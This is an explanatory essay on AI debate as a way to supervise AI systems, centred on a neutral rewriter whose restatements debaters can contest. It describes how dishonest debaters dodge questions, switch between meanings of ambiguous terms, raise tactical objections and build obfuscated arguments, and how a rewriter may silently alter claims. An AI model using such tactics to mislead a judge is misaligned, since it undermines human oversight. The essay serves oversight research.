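# Letting AI debaters contest how a neutral rewriter rendered their turns

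## How a debate with a neutral rewriter and a right to object would work

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which debater is right. Training rewards the debater that the judge sides with. In one variant, a third model, the rewriter, restates each turn in plain, uniform prose before the judge reads it, so that style doesn't sway the decision. The rewriter can distort what a debater wrote, so the debaters may be given a right to object to its version.

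### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

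"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but can assess the point once a debater has raised it.

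The method rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a debater's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and his co-authors present this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

They also give a theoretical argument, by analogy with computation, in which the judge is a program H whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. Alone, H(q) settles only the questions that such programs can answer directly. If a debater may supply a supporting statement x, the program can check H(q, x) and so settle every question that has a quickly checkable proof. If an opponent may then reply with y, the first debater wins only if some x survives every possible y. With polynomially many alternating statements, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems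 that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge sees only the one path that the debaters choose through the tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. A rewriter's changes therefore matter more, because a single altered sentence on that path can decide the debate.

The alignment team of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy) in which debate supplies the reward for training systems whose work people cannot check directly. The safety case depends on evidence that the debaters do not hold back good strategies during training, human input that rewards correct answers reliably enough, and a way round obfuscated arguments. These are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation, and they are the known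 weakness in the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth. A neutral rewriter might improve the human input, but it would do nothing about obfuscated arguments.

### How well debate works at present

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few laypeople follow closely, such as supersonic aircraft and exascale computing. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

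Among 92 such judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). About 21% switched from the false statement to the true one, and about 4% switched the other way. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI expert argued for one answer, sometimes the false one, while the judge asked questions. Accuracy did not improve with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after), although the judges grew more confident.

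This result is encouraging, but only to a degree. The judges chose between two options and started below the 50% accuracy that guessing would have given. Those who began with a false belief about the general subject improved most, from 20% to 44%, but were still wrong more often than right.

Weaker AI judges mostly showed no comparable gain. When the judges kept their own beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85.3% to 79.0% was not significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed the judges to start from a given true or false belief, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained significantly. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they would have learned little from a debate. They also caution that the commercial models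 used as judges were close in ability to the debaters.

### What a rewriter could and could not remove

The judges who gained most from debate in that study were people, and people respond to style as well as content. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used manipulative rhetoric. Training can also push debaters towards such rhetoric. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a debater arguing before a weakened judge escalated to bold type, capitals and accusations against its opponent. A rewriter would remove all of this rhetoric and formatting before the judge saw it.

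The rewriter would not remove a calm, plausible falsehood. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges assessed candidate answers that came with explanations. When the answer was wrong, a plain explanation lowered the judges' rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, and a deliberately persuasive one by 12.5. Uniform prose also does not make a weak judge competent. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested an AI judge on 72 student mathematics answers that it had graded badly. The researchers rewrote each answer in a standard format without changing its logic, and the judge still failed significantly on 88.9% of them.

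Neither experiment was a debate or used human judges, so they do not show how much a rewriter would help a person who reads two opposed cases. They do suggest that the benefit is limited. If it is modest, a modest rate of rewriting errors could cancel it, which is the practical reason for giving debaters a right to object.

### The arrangement step by step

Steps 1 to 6 run in order for each turn of the debate. The judge decides the debate at step 7 and takes part earlier only if it also rules on objections.

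1. A debater writes its original turn, in whatever style it likes.
2. The rewriter, which has no stake in who wins, restates the turn in plain prose. Its version is the rendering.
3. Both debaters inspect the rendering beside the original.
4. Either of them may file an objection, which is a formal claim that the rewriter got a particular passage wrong. The objection identifies the passage and states what the rendering added, dropped or changed.
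5. An adjudicator, who may or may not be the judge of the debate, compares the two versions of the passage and rules. It sustains the objection if it accepts it, and otherwise rejects it.
6. If the adjudicator has sustained the objection, the rewriter corrects the passage. If not, the rendering stands.
7. When the turns are complete, the judge reads the renderings and decides the debate.

The standard in step 5 is fidelity, meaning how far the rendering keeps the original's claims, qualifications, evidence and inferences. A misrendering adds, drops or changes something that is relevant to whether the argument is sound. A change only in wording is not a misrendering, even if the debater preferred its own words.

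This outline leaves several details open. The judge might learn that a debater objected, or might see only the corrected text. An objection might quote the original at length or name only the missing words. These choices determine whether the process has a leak, meaning a way for rhetoric the rewriter removed to reach the judge through an objection.

### A worked example

Take a debate over whether a hospital should give a certain drug to all its adult patients. The example is invented. Debater A, who is in favour, writes:

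> The trial found the drug cut deaths by about a third in patients over 65; nobody serious disputes this.

The rewriter gives:

> A trial found that the drug cut deaths by a third.

The rewriter was right to remove the last clause, "nobody serious disputes this", because it offers no evidence about the drug. A could also answer any counterexample by saying that a doctor who disputes the finding isn't serious. If A had written that four named medical societies accept the result, that would have been some evidence, and the rewriter should have kept it.

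Two other omissions are errors. The rewriter dropped "about," so the judge can't tell that a third is an approximation. It also dropped "in patients over 65," which is more serious in a debate about all adults because the judge can't tell whom the finding covered. A faithful rendering would read: "The trial found that the drug cut deaths by about a third in patients over 65."

The rewriter also changed "the trial" to "a trial". This could matter a good deal if the debaters have mentioned two trials. If they have mentioned only one, the change doesn't affect the argument, and an objection to it would be spurious, meaning that it disputes a rendering that was faithful on the point, whether by mistake or for advantage. So an adjudicator sometimes needs to know more of the debate than the disputed sentence.

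Either side might gain from the misrendering. It makes A's claim stronger, because the evidence now seems to cover every adult patient, and a judge who takes the sentence at face value will move towards A. It also makes the claim easier to refute. Debater B can reply that the trial reported this figure only for patients over 65, and A then looks careless or dishonest over something it never wrote.

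The system relies on the debaters to catch the rewriter's mistakes. Let p be A's probability of winning if the judge reads a faithful rendering, and p′ its probability of winning if the judge reads the wrong one. The error changes A's probability of winning by p′ − p and, because the game is zero-sum, B's by p − p′. Any error that changes these probabilities therefore harms exactly one debater, who then has a motive to object. This is the best reason to expect debaters to do a good job of catching the rewriter's mistakes.

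This reasoning assumes, though, that both debaters estimate p′ correctly. Suppose p is 50%. A expects the judge to accept the broad claim and puts p′ at 60%. B expects to refute it and puts p′ at 40%. Each thinks the error helps its own side, so neither objects, and the judge reads a rendering that both know is wrong. A debater also has reason to object to faithful renderings if objecting brings some other benefit, such as a second chance to put "nobody serious disputes this" before the judge.

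### How rewriters go wrong

In the example, the rewriter drops qualifications, but current models also add them. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers and tracked what happened to each original claim. They sorted the outcomes into six classes, which apply equally well to a debater's claims. The invented renderings below illustrate each class using A's sentence.

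| Outcome | A possible rendering of A's claim |
|---|---|
| Kept | The trial found that the drug cut deaths by about a third in patients over 65. |
| Strengthened | A trial found that the drug cut deaths by a third. |
| Weakened | The trial found that the drug may have reduced deaths in patients over 65. |
| Scoped | In the hospitals that took part, the drug cut deaths by about a third in patients over 65. |
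| Retracted | The trial does not establish that the drug cut deaths in patients over 65. |
| Dropped | The rendering leaves the trial out. |

The instruction strongly affected how often the models changed claims. When asked only to polish, they weakened or narrowed between 3% and 11% of the claims. Under most of the prompts that mentioned peer review, the share was between 14% and 33%. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, also retracted 7.9% of the claims when it had to make a paragraph hold up under review, while no other model retracted more than 1%. Asking for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph, with no mention of reviewers, produced most of the same behaviour. This evidence suggests that telling a debate rewriter to be accurate is risky, because the model may correct the debater's claims instead of restating them. A rewriter's job is closer to polishing, but it requires changing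 more of the wording, and the error rate could be higher.

Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected something the authors had overstated. In a debate, such corrections would still be misrenderings. If A overstates its case, B should be the one to expose it, and a rewriter that quietly repairs the claim protects A from a deserved attack. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) applies the right standard. Its instructions for comparing two restatements of an argument are to choose the one that better captures the argument as it stands, including its gaps and fallacies, and to give no credit for repairs.

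Research also bears indirectly on errors like the loss of "over 65". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) treats a summary as overgeneralised if it draws a general conclusion where the original drew none. Even a change from past to present tense can have this effect, because "the drug cut deaths" describes one sample of patients and "the drug cuts deaths" describes patients at large. There is less evidence on words like "about". *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. The count covered words such as "may" and "likely" but not "about", and comparing two periods cannot establish that the models caused the fall.

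Some objections will be hard to rule on. Liao and colleagues used one model to label the qualifications that the source did not support, and a second coder agreed with it only moderately (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Other models that repeated the tracking also ranked GPT-6 Astra first for retractions, but they agreed less about which claims it had retracted.

### Who could decide an objection

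There are at least five candidates for the role of adjudicator.

- The rewriter itself could reconsider the passage, which is cheap but leaves it to rule on its own mistake.
- The judge of the debate could decide, with full knowledge of what is at stake in the argument, but would have to read the original passage and its rhetoric to do so.
- A separate model could compare the two versions and pass only the corrected text to the judge.
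- The opponent could decide by consent, so that a correction goes through whenever the other debater accepts it.
- A fixed rule could decide, for instance that every number, hedge and restriction to a group of patients in the original must reappear in the rendering.

In the drug example, the fixed rule would restore both "about" and "over 65" without anyone having to use judgment, but it would not settle whether "a trial" matters. Requiring B's consent would work if the correction did not hurt B's case, but B would refuse if B was planning to attack the broad claim. The separate model would resemble the independent model in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), which rules on each challenge and rebuttal. That model can find for the challenge, find for the rebuttal or leave the point unresolved, and it produces no arguments of its own. But it rules on the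 merits of arguments, which is a different task from ruling on whether a rewrite is faithful.

The following cases are relevant to four questions. Who should decide objections? Do objections expose the judge to the rhetoric the rewriter removed? How can the rules discourage unfounded objections without discouraging valid ones? And can debaters who want to win be relied on to check the rewriter?

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole arrangement. The nearest precedent is probably *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which debaters wrote free text, quoted evidence and contested each other's arguments before a judge who could interact with them. No third party reworded what they wrote. Evidence about the full arrangement therefore has to come from experiments on parts of it and from older institutions, such as courts that use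 interpreters, where someone must decide whether a restatement was fair.

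## Early debate rules: formal objections, cross-examination and verified quotations

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI worked out detailed rules for objections in debate, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described in *Writeup* (2020). These objections dispute what the opponent argued, not how a rewriter restated it. The rules are still relevant to rewriting because the team ran into a problem that any system of objections will share. It is hard to establish what a debater meant once the debater has a reason to say that it meant something else.

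People stood in for highly capable AI systems as the debaters. One debater defended the correct answer to a physics puzzle and stayed honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. One puzzle asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

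Debates in free text did not work reliably, even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater often dodged questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, then asked a question of its own. Judges lost track of which points a debater had answered.

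Closer reading would not have solved this, because a judge who lacks expertise can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gave the example of a listener who knows no physics and hears two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake. The debaters know which mistake is real, so the team designed rules that let them direct the judge to it.

### A round under the 2019 rules

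1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Each writes an argument of two to four supporting claims without seeing the other's. The argument, including the claim or objection that it supports, must fit within 250 characters.
2. Both debaters then object to parts of each other's arguments, again simultaneously. An objection may dispute a single claim or the way the claims fit together. A debater may raise as many objections as it likes within a total of 250 characters.
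3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. If any challenged objections remain, one of them becomes the subject of a new round. This step is called recursion, and whoever wins the new round wins the whole debate.
5. The rounds end when no challenged objection remains or the debate reaches a fixed depth. The judge then concentrates on the last round and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

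Barnes and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one objects that there are eight. In the next round they dispute whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and in the last, whether there are two or one between 5 and 10, so the judge never has to count the primes up to 20.

If a debater conceded an objection to a rendering, the rendering would simply be corrected by agreement. It is less clear what a judge should infer from a concession in a debate. The rules told the judge to assume that a conceded objection was probably valid, and the team was fairly sure that this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, because that objection may then decide the whole debate. The honest debater gains by challenging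 the objection only if that gives it a better chance of winning than conceding would. The decisions to object and to concede may therefore reflect tactics more than the merits of the objection.

By the same calculation, an objection that fails 85% of the time can be worth making. The stakes can be lower for objections to renderings. If a sustained objection only corrects a passage, a losing debater can't save its whole case with one, but it also loses nothing by trying unless the rules penalize objections.

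The team later revised its rules to address a problem that Barnes and Christiano call looping in *Debate update* (December 2020). If the rules pick at random which debater chooses the next topic, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever its turn comes, and the debate never reaches a point that the judge can settle. Under the revised rules, a debater must give up a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next. If neither debater is willing to do so, the debate ends, and if both are, the rules pick one of them at random.

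Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows of a real mistake can take several penalties before reaching it and recover them when the judge sees the mistake, whereas a dishonest debater facing a sound argument takes penalties and finds no mistake. The scheme therefore depends on the judge getting the final, narrow question right. An adjudicator of renderings would have to be just as reliable for a penalty to deter spurious objections without also deterring valid ones.

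### The ambiguity problem

The stricter format also let dishonest debaters exploit ambiguous terms, because 250 characters weren't enough to define terms fully. One argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air inside it, or only the ice that remains. The remaining ice does displace more water than before, but the displacement of the whole object doesn't change, so the tub doesn't overflow.

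The debater switched between the two meanings. It said it had meant the ice alone when its opponent disputed the rise in displacement, and the whole iceberg when its opponent disputed the overflow.

In the general form, a debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two readings. One reading is true but doesn't imply Y, and the other implies Y but is false. When either claim is attacked, the debater defends it using the reading that makes that claim true. This closely resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism.

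A judge can't simply penalise ambiguity, because with so little space the honest debater will be ambiguous too. Recursion makes the problem worse, since it separates a small piece of an argument from the context that makes its meaning clear.

The same trick could work against a rewriter. Suppose A had written in the drug debate that the drug cut deaths by about a third, "chiefly in patients over 65". The figure could describe all the patients in the trial, with most of the lives saved among the older ones, or only the older patients, with little effect on anyone else. If the rewriter picks one reading, A can wait to see how the judge and B respond, then object that it meant the other. Unless the rules fix the meaning earlier, an adjudicator has no good way to tell this tactic from a genuine correction.

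### Cross-examination of a frozen copy

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but dropped the idea because a debate can branch in too many directions. Chelsea Voss, in a conversation with Christiano, suggested asking an earlier version of the debater, one without the later knowledge, what a statement meant. This is possible with an AI system because a developer can save its state and run it again. A statement then means whatever its author would have said it meant immediately after writing it.

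Barnes and colleagues call the procedure cross-examination, and it works as follows.

1. A debater chooses an earlier claim, objection or answer by its opponent and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
2. The system creates a copy of the opponent as it was just after it wrote that text. The copy knows nothing of what happened later.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The questioner may put the same question to several fresh copies, perhaps ten, which cannot communicate with each other. It then picks the answer that it wants to show.
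5. The question and the chosen answer enter the transcript in place of an argument. The judge doesn't see the rest of the questioning.

In the primes debate, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means. If the range includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, but adding them to the primes up to 5 counts 5 twice, so the total of five primes up to 10 is wrong. If the range excludes 5, its only prime is 7, so the claim of two primes is false. The copy excludes 5, so the honest debater attacks the claim of two primes. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition.

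The procedure also makes debate more powerful in theory. Suppose a debater lies about the final state of a computation with 2ⁿ steps. The debater gives the computation's starting, halfway and final states. At least one half must contain an error, so the opponent chooses that half and the debater gives the state at its midpoint. After n halvings, a single faulty step is left, which the judge can check. This works as long as each state is short enough to write out. If a state is longer than the whole transcript, the debater can only describe it loosely, and can reinterpret the description whenever the opponent attacks it.

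With frozen copies, the opponent can ask for any single digit of any state. If the copies answer consistently, the debater has in effect committed itself to a full record of the computation without anyone writing it out. If they contradict each other, the opponent can show the judge. Barnes and colleagues report that using frozen copies extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, roughly the class of problems whose answers have proofs of exponential length.

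Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded in their revision that, with realistic debaters, cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is and so doesn't know what to ask. Objections to renderings largely avoid this difficulty, because the original turn and the rendering are both short enough for a debater to compare line by line.

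### The frozen copy in the drug debate

In the drug debate, the system would save a copy of A just after A wrote its turn, before the rewriter rendered the turn or B replied. After the rewriter dropped "in patients over 65", B or an adjudicator would ask the copy, "Does the figure of about a third apply only to patients over 65?"

The copy doesn't know that the rewriter dropped those words or which part of the argument B will attack, but A will soon know both. A gains by calling the age group incidental if the judge seems to accept the broader claim, and by insisting on the restriction if B has pointed out whom the figure covered. Courts have a similar problem with witnesses who revise their testimony once they know how it hurts them.

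Each answer that the copy might give leaves A exposed somewhere.

| The copy's answer | What B can attack |
|---|---|
| Only patients over 65 | The step from a finding about older patients to a policy for all adults |
| All adult patients | The account of the trial, which reported the figure only for patients over 65 |
| Different answers from different copies | The inconsistency, by showing the judge a contradictory answer |
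| No clear answer | The evasion, by showing the judge the question and the reply |

This works even if the copy is dishonest, as long as it commits A to a position before A knows which position will be convenient.

### How far an adjudicator could rely on the copy

Commitment is enough in an ordinary debate, because B can attack whatever A commits to. An adjudicator of renderings needs to know what A actually wrote in the turn. The copy has the same interest in winning as A does, and it knows that the debate is about all adults. It might answer "all adult patients" and hope that B has no access to the trial, even though A wrote "in patients over 65". Where the wording is clear, the adjudicator should follow it, because otherwise the copy's answer could add a claim to the rendering that A never made in that turn. The copy is therefore useful mainly for sentences like the one with "chiefly",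 where the original supports more than one reading.

These are also the sentences where the copy is least trustworthy. If A wrote "chiefly" to keep both readings available, the copy shares that plan and may refuse to choose between them. Barnes and colleagues expected this and suggested that the questioner rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge the evasion. They also accepted that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the procedure. A simpler remedy for a rendering is to have the rewriter keep the ambiguous wording if the copy will not choose, so that B can attack A's claim as vague.

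The allowance of about ten attempts suits its original purpose, because a debater that picks between two readings at random will give the same answer all ten times in only one case in 512. But the allowance is dangerous for a ruling on fidelity. If an honest copy gives the right reading 95% of the time, the chance of at least one slip in ten independent answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the rules let B show only the wrong answer. An adjudicator should see all ten answers, or at least how many agreed.

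Cross-examination could also let a debater get rhetoric past the rewriter if the judge reads the copy's answers unedited. A copy may use 200 characters, and A's "nobody serious disputes this" takes up only 28. Restricting the copy to yes or no would mostly prevent this, as would sending its answers to an adjudicator who isn't the judge.

The procedure's behavior in training is more doubtful. It assumes that a debater can predict what its opponent's copy will say and so knows which questions to ask. One reader of the 2020 post doubted this even for debaters that are copies of each other, since each may focus on its own side. The reply was that the two could share their internal computations as well as their weights, though this remained uncertain.

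Barnes and colleagues had a related worry about dishonest debaters. Such a debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own frozen copies, even though the opponent and the copies are all the same model as the debater. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but can't coordinate in secret. They thought the game had no equilibrium, in which case training might never settle on a stable strategy.

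People can't be frozen, so the team also designed alternatives for debates between humans. In one, each debater has a partner outside the room. If debater A suspects that B has changed what an earlier statement meant, B's partner reads the debate only up to that statement and answers the same question B answered. A's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from B's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for A's team. The designers had not tested this, and a reader found a flaw. A team whose chance of winning has fallen below half does better to call for the guess immediately, because even a blind guess is right half the time. The reader proposed that a spurious challenge should have almost no chance of winning, which is a good standard for objections to renderings too. The December revision dropped the guess but kept the partner, who now only answers the question.

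That revision also added a more neutral role, the "question-definer". The physics puzzles themselves were sometimes ambiguous, so debaters could ask this person to rule on what a puzzle's wording meant. The question-definer saw the queries and some similar puzzles but not the debate or the answer, and so could not know which reading would help which debater.

An adjudicator for disputed renderings could work in nearly the same way, comparing the two versions of a passage without learning which debater was ahead. It would still need enough of the debate to settle disputes that depend on context, such as the one over "a trial".

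### Checking words instead of meanings

Cross-examination relies on an interested party to explain what it meant. Experiments published from 2023 onwards relied instead on a much simpler check of whether certain words appear in a source. The 2020 rules already had a small version of this. A debater could number a piece of text and refer back to it, and the judge could trust that the number stood for exactly that text.

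The later experiments used QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, mostly about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and whatever they quoted. In a 2023 update on its debate research, Anthropic described how it checked quotations. The debaters, which were versions of its Claude 2 model, put their quotations between markers. A program searched the story for each one and labelled it verified if it matched and unverified if it didn't. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Even a harmless copying error made a quotation unverified, so nobody had to decide whether an error was serious.

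*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used human debaters and highlighted exact quotations in yellow. Each turn could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave AI debaters the same kind of quotation tool as Anthropic's. Human judges who read these debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only the question and answers. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

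Khan and colleagues limit their results to debates with verifiable evidence. Without it, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was correct, and the judge could not tell that the story was made up.

The same program could do part of an adjudicator's work. If A objects that the rendering lost "in patients over 65", a string match can confirm that those words are in A's turn and missing from the rendering. An objection that cites words A never wrote would fail automatically. The check takes almost no compute and favours neither side, so it should be the first step in handling any objection.

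It can't settle whether the missing words matter. A rendering that says "patients older than 65" is faithful, but a search for "over 65" finds nothing. The opposite error is worse. Consider this invented rendering:

> The trial found that the drug cut deaths by about a third, and it included patients over 65.

The rewrite contains "about", "a third" and "patients over 65", so it would satisfy a rule requiring every number, hedge and patient group to reappear. But a reader would think the figure covered everyone in the trial.

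An exact quotation can also mislead. B could quote A word for word as writing that "the drug cut deaths by about a third", leave out the qualification that followed, and attack A for overstating the evidence.

### Whether opponents correct misleading quotations

The story experiments give some idea of how often an opponent corrects this. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* compared debate with consultancy, using human experts who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 74% of the time with consultancy and 84% with debate (p = 0.04), even though consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than the two debaters combined (402 characters against 362). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong decision, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

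So exact quotation gives limited protection when one side chooses what to quote, and it helps considerably if an opponent can quote the missing passage. But in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. Khan and colleagues found much the same with AI debaters. Human judges most often made mistakes because the correct side argued weakly, usually with poorly chosen quotations.

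Sometimes debaters can see the same text but disagree about what it means. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a story is travelling. One debater says that they are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and quotes a character who expects to build up a good-sized community. The other says that they are travelling to make money, and quotes a grandfather who boasts of a hundred million dollars. Each then accuses the other of misinterpreting its quotation. A string match can confirm that both quotations are in the story, but someone still has to read them and decide who is right. Disputes over whether a rendering keeps the meaning of a turn would also need this kind of judgment.

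Quotation could also reveal a debater's style to the judge. In these experiments, the debaters quoted a story that neither had written, but to prove a misrendering, A would quote its own turn in the style that the rewriter had removed. The program should therefore report its result to the adjudicator and keep the quoted text from the judge. The judge should see quotations from outside evidence, and the rewriter should copy them unchanged, because a paraphrase would no longer match the source.

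### What later debates kept

The later experiments kept verified quotations, length limits and, for at least the opening turns, the rule that debaters write without seeing each other's text. They dropped formal objections, concessions and recursion. Anthropic planned to impose no structure and let debaters and judges develop their own norms through training. The judge would weigh the whole exchange instead of one final dispute. Anthropic expected this to make debate less brittle, but it also expected that some questions would take a great deal of effort to resolve and that others would perhaps be impossible to resolve.

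Arnesen and colleagues followed the same pattern when they trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B, to win debates. By the end of training, its speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start, and the judge's accuracy had risen by four percentage points. But there was little sign that rebuttals influenced the judge. Accuracy was 77% with debates and 75% when the judge read arguments for both sides from models that had never seen each other's speeches. Stronger models may well rebut better, but the result is a reason for caution about dropping formal objections altogether, because a debater that answers a misrendering only in its next speech may not change the judge's mind.

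The older ideas have lasted better in theoretical work. UK AISI wants complexity theorists to work on alternative debate protocols, and its research agenda lists cross-examination as one of them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) contains a proof in which one debater simulates a computation step by step, the other points to an alleged error, and the verifier checks only that location. This method can decide any problem that debate can decide, in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

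An objection to a rendering has the same form, since it names one passage and one alleged error. The proof relies on a verifier that can tell for certain whether a single step is correct. A program comes close to that certainty when it checks numbers and missing words. The adjudicator has to use judgment to decide whether a meaning has changed, and the debaters will have an interest in the decision.

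## The Habermas Machine: people criticise an AI's draft of their views

One way to judge whether an AI's rewrite has changed a meaning is to ask the people whose words it rewrote. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system that does roughly this. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

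The Habermas Machine mediates between people who disagree about a political question. It writes one statement for the whole group, whereas a debate rewriter would restate each person's opinion separately. A group statement has to compromise and leave things out, which a rendering shouldn't do. The participants' task is still close to a debater's, because they read an AI's wording of what they think and point out what is wrong with it.

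### A round of deliberation

Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. Each round took about 15 minutes.

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually a position and a reason for it.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the candidates. The system combines these predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs, and keeps the winner.
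4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the top one becomes the group's initial statement.
5. Each participant privately writes a critique of the initial statement.
6. The model reads the opinions, the initial statement and the critiques, and writes new candidates. The system selects among them as before, and the participants rank the results.
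7. The participants say whether they prefer the initial statement or the top revised one.

### What the experiments found

In total, 5,734 adults in the UK took part. Most came from an online crowdsourcing platform, but 200 formed a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. Endorsement of the group statements was similarly high in the assembly.

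To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators were not professionals, but they received some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. This experiment had no critique round, so it compares only first drafts.

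In three other experiments, which included critiques and had 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. The researchers then tested, with 245 people, whether participants favoured the revision only because they had put work into it. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the statements they ranked came from a version of the system that was not given those critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher. This is good evidence that they preferred the revised text at least partly because of what the critiques said, and not only because they had had a say.

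The critiques also changed whose views the statement reflected. The researchers estimated this by converting each text into numbers that represent its meaning and placing it on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. In divided groups, the minority averaged 29% of members. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, so the minority criticises it, and the revision then moves towards the minority.

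### Who decides whether a criticism is right

In effect, the model that wrote the draft also judges the critiques of it. It reads them all and writes a new draft, with no separate ruling on each critique, and it can adopt, soften or ignore any of them without giving a reason.

Participants can check the revision by voting to keep the old statement, but they vote on each statement as a whole. A participant whose criticism the model didn't address may still choose the revision because other parts improved. An objection in a debate concerns one passage, so a vote on the whole text can't settle whether that passage is right.

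The machine handles rhetoric well because participants send their critiques only to the system. If a critique is angry, the rest of the group sees only the resulting change to the statement, in the model's words. A debate could copy this by sending objections to the rewriter and showing the judge only the corrected passage.

An objection could still add new substance. Someone in a deliberation may use a critique to raise a consideration that their opinion left out, and this may help the group. But if debater A objected to the rendering of the drug trial and mentioned a second trial, a rewriter that included the second trial would have given A an extra turn.

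### Why approval is a poor test of fidelity

The developers trained the reward model on participants' rankings and the writing model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, so the whole system is optimised for approval. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement and how good its argument was. These ratings don't measure how accurately the statement reflected what they had written.

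In the closest thing to a test of fidelity, 155 outside raters compared the machine's statements with the human mediators'. They rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings of whether the statements fairly summarised the opinions showed no statistical difference. The machine's statements therefore got more approval without being detectably fairer to the source, although there may have been too few of these ratings to detect a small difference.

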